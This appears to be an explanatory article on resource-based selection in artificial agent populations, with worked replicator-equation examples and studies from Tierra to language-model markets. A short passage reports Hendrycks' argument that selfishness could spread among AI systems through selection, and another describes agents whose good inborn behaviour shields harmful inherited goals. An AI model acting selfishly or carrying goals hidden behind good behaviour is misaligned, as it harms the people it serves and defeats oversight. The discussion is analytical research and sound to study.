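# Resource-based selection in populations of learning agents and the behaviours it rewards

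## What resource-based selection is

Resource-based selection is a form of evolution in populations of artificial agents that must obtain resources to survive. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Each agent has a store of a resource it needs to keep running, such as simulated energy, money or computing time. Acting uses up the resource, but some actions replenish it. Agents that run out are removed, while those with a surplus produce slightly altered copies of themselves. Over many rounds, the types that manage their stores well become common, although nobody has scored them or told them what to do. Researchers have built such populations for decades, at first from short programs and simple rules, and later from neural networks and language models.

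### The life of one agent

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world that can hold more than 60,000 agents at once. The world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, with land, water and two other resources, energy and biomass. Each agent has a small neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. At every time step, the network takes in the agent's sensor readings and outputs one action. The sensors register the agent's age, health and stores, the contents of its cell, and in some versions a compass direction or a view of nearby cells. The network is the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

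Each agent starts in the cell behind its parent, with a fixed amount of the parent's resources. It can rest, turn, step forward, eat or reproduce, and in some versions attack. Every action uses a little energy and water, and resting uses the least energy. Eating moves a fixed amount of one resource from the cell into the agent's stomach, which has a limited capacity. If the agent uses more of a critical resource than it has, its health falls quickly. At zero health it dies and drops whatever it was carrying, which other agents can eat. Age also does increasing damage, so even a good forager eventually dies. The reproduce action succeeds if the agent has gathered more biomass than its own body requires. The simulator then gives the child the parent's weights, with a little random noise added to each.

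An agent's *resource balance* is its store of energy, money or computing time, which it gains by acting and spends on living, acting and copying itself. A *heritable trait* is anything that passes from parent to copy. Here that means the weights, but elsewhere it may be program code, a reward function or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives before its task). A *mutation* is a change that happens during copying. An agent's *fitness* is the number of copies it can expect to leave, so a fitter agent is not necessarily stronger, more intelligent or more useful to anyone.

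*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simpler world in which each agent's only resource is energy. Energy starts at its maximum of 3, falls by 0.025 at every step and rises by 1 with each piece of food, so one piece replaces the energy lost over 40 steps. An agent that never eats reaches zero after 120 steps, and the simulation removes it once it has stayed below zero for 200 more. Each time an agent keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces a copy of itself. Since no agent lives longer than 650 steps, each can produce at most four copies.

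### What makes it selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, or differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three conditions hold.

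The third condition, in that wording, is slightly too strict. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that fitness itself need not be heritable, so long as some trait is. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

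The agent's life meets each condition. Variation comes from random noise in the copying, heredity from the copying itself, and differential propagation from the balance, which determines which agents die and which can reproduce. Bejjani and colleagues also ran their world with different amounts of noise, and the results show the trade-off between variation and heredity. Populations with a tenth of the usual noise developed no new behaviour and died out. Those with ten times the usual noise also died out, presumably because a child then resembled its parent hardly more than it resembled an unrelated agent.

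Godfrey-Smith treats pure culling, in which some types die faster and none reproduce, as only part of natural selection. A market that bankrupts bad agents but never copies good ones would change its mix of agents for a while and then stop, because no new agents would appear.

Lewontin also noted that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity. A system prompt can therefore do the job of a gene, and two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Selection without scarcity complicates the definition of fitness. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual splits into two, but one type does so after a day and the other after two days. The types are equally fit if fitness is the number of offspring per individual. But each day the fast type doubles while the slow type grows by a factor of √2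 (about 1.41), so after ten days one fast founder has 1,024 descendants and one slow founder has 32. Where generations overlap, as they do in most agent populations, fitness therefore depends on how fast copies are made as well as how many.

### Selection by resources, selection by score, and learning

In resource-based selection, agents reproduce without a designer's formula scoring them. In the world of Hamon and colleagues, for example, any agent that keeps its energy up for long enough reproduces, however it compares with the rest. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, a designer writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate solution, and the program copies and mutates the high scorers. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* describes the fitness function as the place where the engineer puts in everything specific to the problem.

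The biologist Thomas Ray thought it mattered a great deal whether organisms evolve freely or under a designer's score. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he argued that organisms under a designer's score cannot "invent their own fitness functions", whereas freely evolving ones will find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would have thought of. PolyWorld, a simulation Larry Yaeger describes in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, uses an improvised score only to support the population until it can sustain itself. The score gives points for eating, mating, moving, living a full span and dying with energy in reserve. Once births keep the numbers up, the simulation stops using the score and there is "no fitness function except survival".

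The border is less sharp than this suggests. Ray (1996) later classed some systems as only partly natural, including one in which two virtual creatures compete for possession of a block, because the goal is fixed but reaching it depends on the opponent. Somebody also always writes the rules of the world. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a recent population of neural-network cells that die when their energy reaches zero, any species down to its last three members receives a subsidy. The agents in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) are not scored, but the experimenters chose the settings of their world with a genetic algorithm that scored each candidate world by how long its inhabitants lived.

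The hardest case to classify is a market of language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents arithmetic problems and a starting balance of 1,000 units each. All twenty ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In one version, every answer earned 100 units and every wrong answer also incurred a fine of 500, so an agent had to answer four in five problems correctly to maintain its balance. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one that used a mutated copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues concede that this is akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

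The remaining difference between score-based and resource-based selection is in what the designer fixes. A designer who uses scores judges behaviour directly, while one who uses resources sets how much each action consumes or yields. Any behaviour that brings in enough resources to sustain itself can then persist, including behaviour the designer never imagined. This matters in practice for harmful behaviour. A score can subtract points for attacking a neighbour, but when selection depends solely on an agent's resource balance, attacks become rarer only if attacking is a poor way to gain resources.

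Reinforcement learning differs from both in that a single agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its own weights during its lifetime to collect more. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues keep the same weights from birth to death, and only the make-up of the population improves. "The only way an agent changes is through mutation," Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026). The two processes can also run together. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), reinforcement learning tunes the weights of each agent's network within a lifetime, while evolution alters the network's layout from one generation to the next.

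### Survival without a wish to survive

Agents in such a world need not be trying to stay alive. Suppose one agent's weights happen to make it turn back towards water when it is far inland, and another's do not. The first lives longer and leaves more copies, and the copies turn back too. This can happen without either agent representing its own death or minding it.

Something very similar happened on the simulated beaches of Bejjani and colleagues. Agents that strayed inland died there for lack of water, and their biomass piled up on the dry land, out of reach of the population in the sea. In all four runs on a map of 256 by 256 cells, agents with a compass evolved to walk inland, eat and return. These agents have no memory, so they cannot carry a plan from one step to the next. Their weights produce the round trip, and agents with such weights left more descendants. In the four runs without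 a compass, the behaviour never appeared and every population died out. Selection can only spread a useful behaviour that mutation has already produced, so it does not guarantee survival either.

Language models can reason about survival, so Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell their agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. The agents also received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. In the market with fines for errors, average accuracy still rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Some of that rise may come from the way the prompts mutated, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in a comparison population where removal and copying were random, though with ten runs this smaller change was not statistically significant. The final gap between 94% and 67% was significant, and it is the part of the rise attributable to selection.

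Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same reasoning to selfishness in future AI systems, arguing that it can spread without anyone designing it in, if selfish agents leave more successors. This is right about what selection requires, but whether selfish agents do leave more successors depends on which behaviours their environment rewards.

### From Tierra to language models

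Populations of this type predate most of the methods now used in them; *Creativity in Evolution* includes examples going back to a 1957 model. The best-known early one is Tierra, which Ray introduced in 1991. It began with a single 80-instruction program that copied itself in a block of computer memory. Processor time served as energy and memory as space, and parasites soon evolved. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported at the time that a routine called the reaper removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, so death did not depend on running out of energy. In PolyWorld, which followed in 1994, running a neural network used energy and carcasses became food.

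Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell brought the idea into social science with Sugarscape, which they presented in a 1996 book. Its agents differ in eyesight and metabolism, walk to the richest patch of sugar they can see, and burn sugar as they move. In some runs they overpopulate the landscape and ruin it, according to Brookings' *Growing Artificial Societies*. Selection weakened in a variation that let agents leave their remaining sugar to their offspring, and average eyesight got worse. In an interview with Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, Epstein attributed this to inherited wealth shielding the poorly endowed. Graphics processors later made it possible to run tens of thousands of neural networks in one world, and researchers have since put language models into markets and into a landscape modelled on Sugarscape.

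### The forms of harm

A balance records how much an agent has and nothing about where it came from. Energy taken from a neighbour pays for a child as well as energy found on the ground. Some of what spreads in these populations is therefore *harmful behaviour*, which means behaviour that lowers another party's resources, survival or copying, whether or not the agent intends it. (Most of the agents described so far are far too simple to intend anything.)

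Overuse occurs when an agent eats from a shared stock faster than the stock regrows, which reduces everyone's later earnings. Theft moves resources directly from one agent's balance to another's. An attack destroys or damages a rival and may bring an immediate gain, as when an agent in the world of Bejjani and colleagues kills a neighbour and eats what it drops. Spite is harming another at a cost to oneself. It can spread because selection depends on *relative fitness*: a type becomes more common when its fitness exceeds the average of its competitors, and harming competitors lowers that average. In bad or deceptive work, an agent collects payment for a wrong answer or a false promise. The injured party is usually a customer, who is not a member of the population and whose losses appear in no agent's balance.

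## How earned resources turn into copies

An agent's surplus affects evolution only once some rule turns it into copies. The standard model of this step is the *replicator equation*, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, f_i is its growth rate per agent, and f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population. A type's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly, even if its numbers are rising. An absent type stays absent because its x_i is zero, so the equation, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* puts it, "does not invent new strategies".

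Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, derive the equation by counting the agents of each type. If there are z_i agents of type i, then after a short time δ there are z_i(1 + f_iδ). Dividing by the new total gives the type's new share, x_i(1 + f_iδ)/(1 + f̄δ). The share therefore changes by x_i(f_i − f̄)δ/(1 + f̄δ), which is approximately x_i(f_i − f̄)δ when δ is very small.

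### A worked example

Suppose type A earns 12 units a round and type B earns 10. Both pay 8 in upkeep, which leaves surpluses of 4 and 2, and a copy costs 20. An A can then pay for a fifth of a copy each round and a B for a tenth, so the types grow by 20% and 10%. Starting from 100 of each, there are about 619 A's and 259 B's after ten rounds, and A holds 70% of the population. (The continuous equation gives 73%, because it compounds growth at every instant.)

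A earns a fifth more than B but grows twice as fast, because each uses 8 units on upkeep. With an upkeep of 9.5, the surpluses would be 2.5 and 0.5, and A would grow five times as fast. With no upkeep, the growth rates would be 60% and 50%. So a small difference in income becomes a large difference in growth when agents use most of what they earn on upkeep.

Shares, however, depend on the difference between growth rates, which is ten percentage points in all three cases. After ten rounds, A would hold about 66% without upkeep and 72% with an upkeep of 9.5. The ratio matters when something else also reduces the population. If accidents killed 5% of all agents each round, then at an upkeep of 9.5, A's would still multiply, while B's would die out.

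In a case like this one, the population's average fitness never falls. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) show in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* that it rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so it stops rising once A has taken over. But this requires that each type's growth rate not depend on the mix of types in the population. If types grow faster the more common they already are, the type with the largest product of growth coefficient and starting share wins, so a type with a lower growth coefficient can beat a better one if it starts out more common. In more complicated cases, average fitness can fall while selection continues, which allows some types to gain at the others' expense.

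### Rules for copying

In the example, each unit of surplus produced a fraction of a copy. Actual simulations use more definite rules, and the choice of rule affects which way of earning resources leads to the most copies.

Many systems let agents reproduce when their energy reaches a threshold. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents start with 65 units of energy, gain 20 from each plant and can use 30 to produce one offspring whenever they have at least 85. This favours fast earning, and a reserve far above 85 is useful mainly as insurance. Hamon and colleagues instead require 140 steps with energy above a threshold, which puts more weight on saving. Eating more cannot shorten the wait, and any energy above the maximum is lost, so a steady supply is better than occasional large gains.

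A threshold can also make reproduction risky. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) describes a world in which an agent with more than 2 units of energy can divide if a neighbouring cell is free. The parent normally gives half its energy to the child, so both then have less than the parent had before. Wu and colleagues note that the agents' learning rule can reinforce division even when repeated division harms the population.

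Other models copy agents according to their payoffs. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) give every agent the same chance of dying at each step, whatever it has earned. Another agent's offspring takes the empty place, and each candidate's chance of being the parent is proportional to e^(βπ), where π is its average payoff and β is the strength of selection. Agents have no balance to run down, so selection depends only on average income. If the payoffs were the incomes from the worked example, an A would be 7.4 times as likely as a B to become the parent at β = 1, but only 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.1. Upkeep would make no difference, since it would lower both types' payoffs equally.

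Copying can also happen without deaths. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models people who choose an AI assistant and give it general directions. Each person compares results with a random peer and may adopt the peer's choices, with a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve as the payoff gap widens. Imitation of this general kind can also follow the replicator equation, but only if few agents switch at a time. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied agents choosing between two options whose payoffs fall as more agents choose them. The population always settled down when copying worked through births, but when agents imitated each other in proportion to the payoff gap, large steps could make the population overshoot repeatedly, in some cases chaotically.

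Pilgrim and colleagues replaced bankrupt agents with copies of the most profitable ones. In their market with fines, a new agent could survive two wrong answers in a row but not three. To be copied, an agent also had to rank among the top five by profit per round when another agent went bankrupt. Large savings therefore did not help an old agent reproduce, though they protected it from bankruptcy.

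Avoiding ruin matters even more when all copies of an agent face the same risk. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a lineage of identical agents choosing between two actions. The environment rewards the first action in 80% of generations and the second in the other 20%, and only agents that took the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose each leaves two copies. A lineage that always takes the first action leaves 1.6 copies per agent on average, but the first bad generation wipes it out, and only 11% of such lineages last ten generations. If 80% of the agents take the first action and 20% the second, the average falls to 1.36, but the lineage survives and in the long run grows by about 21% a generation. The expected number of copies, the usual measure of fitness, is therefore misleading here, because it is higher for the lineage that dies out. If each agent's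 luck were independent of the others', the first lineage would do better.

Most of these worlds also cap the population, at 2,500 agents in the altruistic-feeding simulation, 1,000 in Hamon and colleagues' simulation and 61 in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*. Under a cap, earning a surplus may not be enough. Suppose the worked example had a cap of 1,000, enforced by a random cull after each round. Starting from 500 of each type, the population would grow to 600 A's and 550 B's, and the cull would leave about 522 and 478. Over repeated rounds B would die out, despite earning a surplus in each one. Because a cap favours agents that outdo others, it can also reward harming rivals. If the simulator blocks births at the limit instead of culling, stored energy becomes more valuable, because an agent that already has enough to copy can fill the next vacancy.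 The order in which agents copy and interact within a round can also change which behaviour is selected.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind built this relationship into a learning algorithm. They wanted to know whether crowding from population growth would make learners give up habits they would otherwise never abandon.

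The agents belong to one or more species, and all members of a species share one neural network. They live on islands, each of which runs its own copy of the same game. One round has four steps:

1. Each species distributes its members over the islands at random, using a probability for each island.
2. The agents on each island play one episode and collect rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning updates each species' network, using the experience of all its members.
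4. For each species, the algorithm works out the average return on each island. Islands where the species did better than its overall average tend to get more of its members in later rounds, and the others get fewer.

In the fourth step, each island's probability depends on a weight. Apart from a term that keeps some members on poor islands, the weight changes by αμ_i(φ_i − φ̄). Here μ_i is the island's current probability, φ_i is the species' average return there, φ̄ is the species' average return over all islands, and α sets the speed of change. The factor (φ_i − φ̄) has the same form as the one in the replicator equation.

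A successful subpopulation therefore grows, and its members soon have to cope with crowding. The total stays at 960 agents, divided equally among the species, so a species that grows on one island shrinks elsewhere, and no species can displace another overall. Leibo and colleagues compare this to migration. The agents also have no resource balance and cannot go bankrupt. Like resource-based selection, though, the method links a group's later size to its earnings.

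In the first experiment, a game called Clamity, each agent is a young clam that can swim until it settles permanently. A settled clam grows a shell and filters food, but clams whose shells touch earn nothing. Settling immediately gives a moderate reward. Much richer patches lie more than ten steps away, but a lone agent gets no reward for crossing the water to reach them. Agents trained alone with ordinary methods never found these patches, and adding a reward for curiosity led to only occasional visits. When many clams start together, crowding drives them outwards until some reach the patches. Agents trained this way went to the patches even when they played alone.

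Changing population sizes were only part of the reason agents found the patches. Agents trained in groups of exactly 32, the size at which most runs had settled on their best islands, also found them, though apparently less reliably. These agents later went back to settling at once. Crowding itself was probably the main cause, and letting the population size change meant the researchers didn't have to guess the right group size.

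The second game, Allelopathy, tested division of labour. Two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth, so agents that eat one kind help those that eat the other. An agent also earns more the longer it keeps eating one kind, which rewards specialising. Four species earned more than one, both per agent and in total, although both set-ups reached the same population size. A single species has to fit both specialisms into one network and choose between them, whereas separate species can gradually take on complementary roles.

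*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea into a research programme on social settings where solving one problem creates the next. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), cites the Malthusian work but relies on competition between hiders and seekers, without linking their numbers to their earnings. Later systems added births and deaths. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents learn during their lives and die if their energy falls below zero. Mintz and Fu's agents also learn until they die. With a death rate of r per step, they have an average of 1/r steps to learn, so learning has more influence when r is low and selection has more when r is high. Selection could increase exploration, reduce it or move it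 towards a middle value, depending on the rewards.

### Where selection fails

The replicator equation describes the average behaviour of an infinite population, as *Redefining Fitness* (2025) shows. In a finite population, chance also affects which agents reproduce. The usual model is the Moran process, in which at each step one agent copies itself and a randomly chosen agent dies. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves that this process approaches the replicator equation when the population is large and fitness differences are small.

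In small populations, *drift*, meaning change due to chance, can overwhelm selection. Suppose an A is 1.2/1.1 times as likely as a B to be the agent that copies itself. A single A among 999 B's then has an 8.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 0.1% for an agent with no advantage. Among nine B's, its chance is 14%, compared with 10% without the advantage, so the advantage makes little difference. The worse type can also take over, as a single B among nine A's does 6.6% of the time. Even a fitter newcomer usually disappears, whatever the population size. Drift also removes diversity. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained after 25 rounds.

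LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, measured how often small populations die out in Avida, a system of self-copying programs. Over 250,000 generations, 47 of 100 populations of ten programs died out, compared with one of 100 populations of twenty and none with thirty or more. Programs in the populations that died out had grown longer and accumulated harmful mutations until their offspring could no longer reproduce. Small size alone was not enough to cause this, since every population of ten survived when the researchers stopped longer programs from mutating more per copy. Drift even helped some of the original survivors, because slightly harmful insertions gave later mutations more code to work on. Those survivors evolved a median of four new abilities, compared with one in the largest populations.

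The usual effect, however, is lower fitness. In a later experiment, LaBar and Adami (2017, *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*) found that populations of 100 reached a lower fitness than populations of 10,000. When they moved programs from both into populations of 50, those from the large populations lost 6% of their fitness, while those from the small ones lost only 1%. The small populations had evolved programs in which mutations were less often slightly harmful, the kind that can spread by drift.

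Mutation can defeat selection at any population size. In the worked example, if half of A's new copies come out as B's, A's own growth falls from 20% to 10%, its advantage is gone, and it eventually disappears. Without upkeep, when the growth rates are 60% and 50%, losing a sixth of the copies would be enough. Bratus and colleagues describe the general form of this problem, the *error threshold*, for strings of symbols that sometimes change in copying. Even if one string is ten times as fit as all the others, a high enough error rate spreads the population almost evenly over every possible string. Long strings are more vulnerable. With a 1% error rate per symbol, a string of ten symbols copies perfectly 90% of the time, and a string of a hundred only 37%.

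Populations can also destroy their own food supply. In three of the five runs by Hamon and colleagues, the population eventually collapsed, which they attribute to the exponential growth of both food and agents. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), predators that learn tend to stabilise simulated ecosystems, while prey that learn often cause swings in numbers and sometimes collapse. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, extinction is certain because the experimenters made food grow back ever more slowly. The replicator equation cannot show these changes in population size because it tracks only each type's share. If upkeep in the worked example rose to 13, both types would earn less than their upkeep, and A's share would keep rising as the population died out.

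## What agents inherit and what they learn

The replicator equation takes each type's growth rate as given. Among agents that learn, this rate depends partly on what happens during their lives. Offspring usually do not inherit what their parents learned, but learning still affects selection. Agents' traits shape what they learn, which affects the resources they gain, and those resources determine whose traits the next generation inherits. Selection therefore acts on inborn traits only through the behaviour that those traits and experience produce together.

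### What can be inherited

Agents that never learn, like those of Bejjani and colleagues, inherit their whole policy, while agents that learn can inherit a policy as a starting point. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks that inherited their weights from earlier generations acquired new knowledge significantly faster.

How long such a head start lasts depends on how fast the agent learns. In Wu and colleagues' model, each agent inherits a table that stores a value for each of three actions in each of 128 situations. Each time the agent acts, it moves the value of that action in its current situation a fifth of the way towards the reward it has just received. After it has taken the same action ten times in the same situation, 11% of the inherited value is left, so inheritance matters most in situations an agent rarely meets.

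An agent can instead inherit a reward function, which is a rule for what counts as a good outcome and contains no behaviour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that an engineer usually writes this rule in AI research, whereas in animals it ultimately comes from evolution. Experience does not change an inherited reward function, because the agent uses it to judge experience. However, a newborn agent has no skills and must survive long enough to learn some.

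An inherited learning procedure leaves even more for the agent to learn. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers evolved the procedures by which simple networks learn, selecting those that led to successful behaviour in a range of environments. Language-model agents can also inherit written advice, such as the system prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where selection could change the prompts but not the model.

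In some systems, parents pass on part of what they have learned. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated animals that start out with a reward for picking up coins, which are useless and take time and energy to collect. Each animal inherits from its mother the size of each reward and an expectation of how much of that reward an animal should have collected by a given age. A mother that has collected more than expected passes on a larger reward, and one that has collected less passes on a smaller one. Bailey then raised the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to as many as 150, so that collecting them could take up enough time to starve the population, but the animals gave up the habit. Animals that waste less time on coins are more likely to become mothers, so their smaller reward for coins spreads. But a mother that collects many coins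 and still reproduces passes on a larger reward for them, so this kind of inheritance can also preserve bad habits.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can change what later generations inherit even when agents pass on nothing they have learned. If the ability to learn a useful behaviour helps agents survive, their lineages last long enough for mutation to make parts of that behaviour inborn. This is called the *Baldwin effect*, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

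*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) shows how much learning can affect evolution in a deliberately extreme case. Each organism is a network with 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each connection has a gene that makes it present, absent or learnable. During its life, the organism tries random settings of its learnable connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have, and they inherit its original genes, not the settings it found.

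There are about a million possible networks (2^20). Without learning, one with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can do nothing until the perfect network turns up by chance. With learning, a network with ten correct connections and ten learnable ones has a 62% chance of finding the solution in 1,000 tries. Making one more connection correct from birth raises the chance to 86%, so the gene for that connection tends to spread. A network with a wrong gene can never succeed, so wrong genes tend to disappear. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, learners found the solution after far fewer than a million organisms had lived, while populations without learning never found it.

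The last few connections tend to stay learnable. An organism with two learnable connections needs four tries on average and one with a single learnable connection needs two, which makes little difference in a life of 1,000 tries. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) write in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that, in general, there is little selection for making a very easily learned behaviour inborn. Hinton and Nowlan also accept that the effect matters only where evolution alone would struggle. If small inherited improvements each bring some benefit, they can accumulate without learning.

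These organisms also recognise the right network when they find it. Every learner needs some way to tell better from worse, and Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin.

### Inherited goals

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let that ability evolve too. Their agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and reproduce once they have stored enough energy. Each has two neural networks, as Mitchell and Forrest describe. The agent inherits its *evaluation network*, which rates its current situation and keeps the same weights for life. It also inherits the starting weights of its *action network*, which chooses which way to move, and these weights change with experience.

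At each step, the agent compares its current rating with the previous one. If the rating has risen, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action in similar situations, and if it has fallen, less likely. If the evaluation network gives a high rating to being near food, an agent that happens to step towards food learns to do so again. An agent whose network gives a high rating to being near predators learns to approach them just as readily, and probably dies young.

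Populations with both learning and evolution survived longest, for 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for those with only learning and 837 for those with only evolution. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) report these averages in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the experiment because the original came without code, learning rates or statistical tests, and they ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps.

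This is the same order as in the original, but populations with fixed networks, which neither learned nor evolved, lasted 905 steps, longer than those that only evolved. Selection probably had too little time, since some of Ackley and Littman's main findings came from runs of more than three million steps. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations that only learned survived for 1,149 steps, longer than populations with networks that both learned and evolved. Over short periods, then, the form of the policy can matter more than whether it evolves.

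In the original long runs, the inherited ratings of food at first varied little between agents, while the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, which required the right rating. Later they were born approaching it, so the rating mattered less and mutations could alter it with little harm. They also described *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An agent can therefore behave well while carrying goals that would teach it to behave badly. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had yet fully analysed the Baldwin-like effect or measured its strength.

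### Fear and social rewards

Inherited goals are easier to study when they consist of only a few numbers. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya used such goals to study when fear of predators evolves. Fear here means a negative reward for being near a predator. Agents have to inherit it because an agent cannot learn from being eaten.

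Prey and predators are discs that push themselves around a square arena and sense how close the objects in front of them are. Prey gain 1 unit of energy from each piece of food, and a predator gains 60% of the energy of any prey it catches. Both use energy to move and to stay alive. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and it may die earlier, with a probability that rises with age and with hunger. Its probability of giving birth at each step is

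b(e) = κ/(1 + exp(ζ − βe))

Here e is the agent's energy, κ is the highest possible probability, and ζ and β set how much energy reproduction requires. The probability follows an S-shaped curve that climbs between 20 and 30 units of energy for prey and between 240 and 260 for predators. One catch typically yields 6 to 10 units, so a predator needs the energy of roughly 25 to 40 catches to reproduce.

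Newborns start with random networks and must learn all their behaviour. They inherit only four weights, which determine their reward at each step:

reward = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of nearest predator)

The founders' weights were close to zero, so the founders had no strong aversions or preferences. Mutation usually changed the weights a little and occasionally a lot. Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times, each for about 10 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators.

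Eating became rewarding for both species. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a fear of predators, but in the other two, most found predators rewarding. In those two runs, the prey evolved a strong reward for being near each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that safety in groups had replaced individual escape. One of the other runs contained both strategies, with one lineage keeping to larger groups and a more solitary one turning away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for several million steps, and the fearful lineage eventually became more common.

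Kanagawa and Doya then gave the predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier. The prey evolved more fear of predators and more attraction to each other. Adding food led to more predators and fewer prey, yet most of the prey evolved a positive reward for being near predators, so fear does not simply increase with the number of predators. When food was scarce, more prey evolved to avoid each other, presumably because staying together made it harder to find enough to eat. These comparisons leave out runs that ended in extinction, including 8 of the 13 with extra food.

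The predators with the widest mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya think this may have kept them from wiping out their prey. In one run that they excluded, predators with a strong reward for eating died out after the number of prey collapsed. But in another, predators that found eating rewarding became unusually numerous, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

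In a control experiment to test whether any serious danger leads to fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pitfalls, which took 10 units of energy from an agent on contact. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls. Food had collected around the pitfalls, and some agents survived three or four collisions. In every run, the agents also evolved a negative reward for being near each other. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting plays a special part in the evolution of fear. The control cannot establish this on its own, because the pitfalls were also less deadly than the predators and had more food around them. It does show that selection can favour an attraction to something harmful if there is enough food nearby.

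### Building a reward to match fitness

Evolving a reward function takes many generations, and when agents affect each other's fitness, the best reward keeps changing as the others change. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simulation can avoid this search by rewarding agents directly for the survival of their genes. At every step, agent i receives

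r_i = Σ_j k(i, j)

The sum runs over all living agents, including i itself, and k(i, j) is the proportion of genes that i and j share. An agent with three living clones receives 4. A relative with half its genes adds 0.5, and an unrelated agent adds nothing. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. An agent could not calculate these rewards itself, so the simulator has to supply them.

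In the main test, five families compete for food on a grid, and the members of each family are genetically identical. An agent eats one unit of food per step and reproduces once it has saved enough. It can also attack a neighbour, and if the neighbour dies, the attacker gets half of its food. There is no mutation, and the genes do not encode the policy, so every change in behaviour comes from learning.

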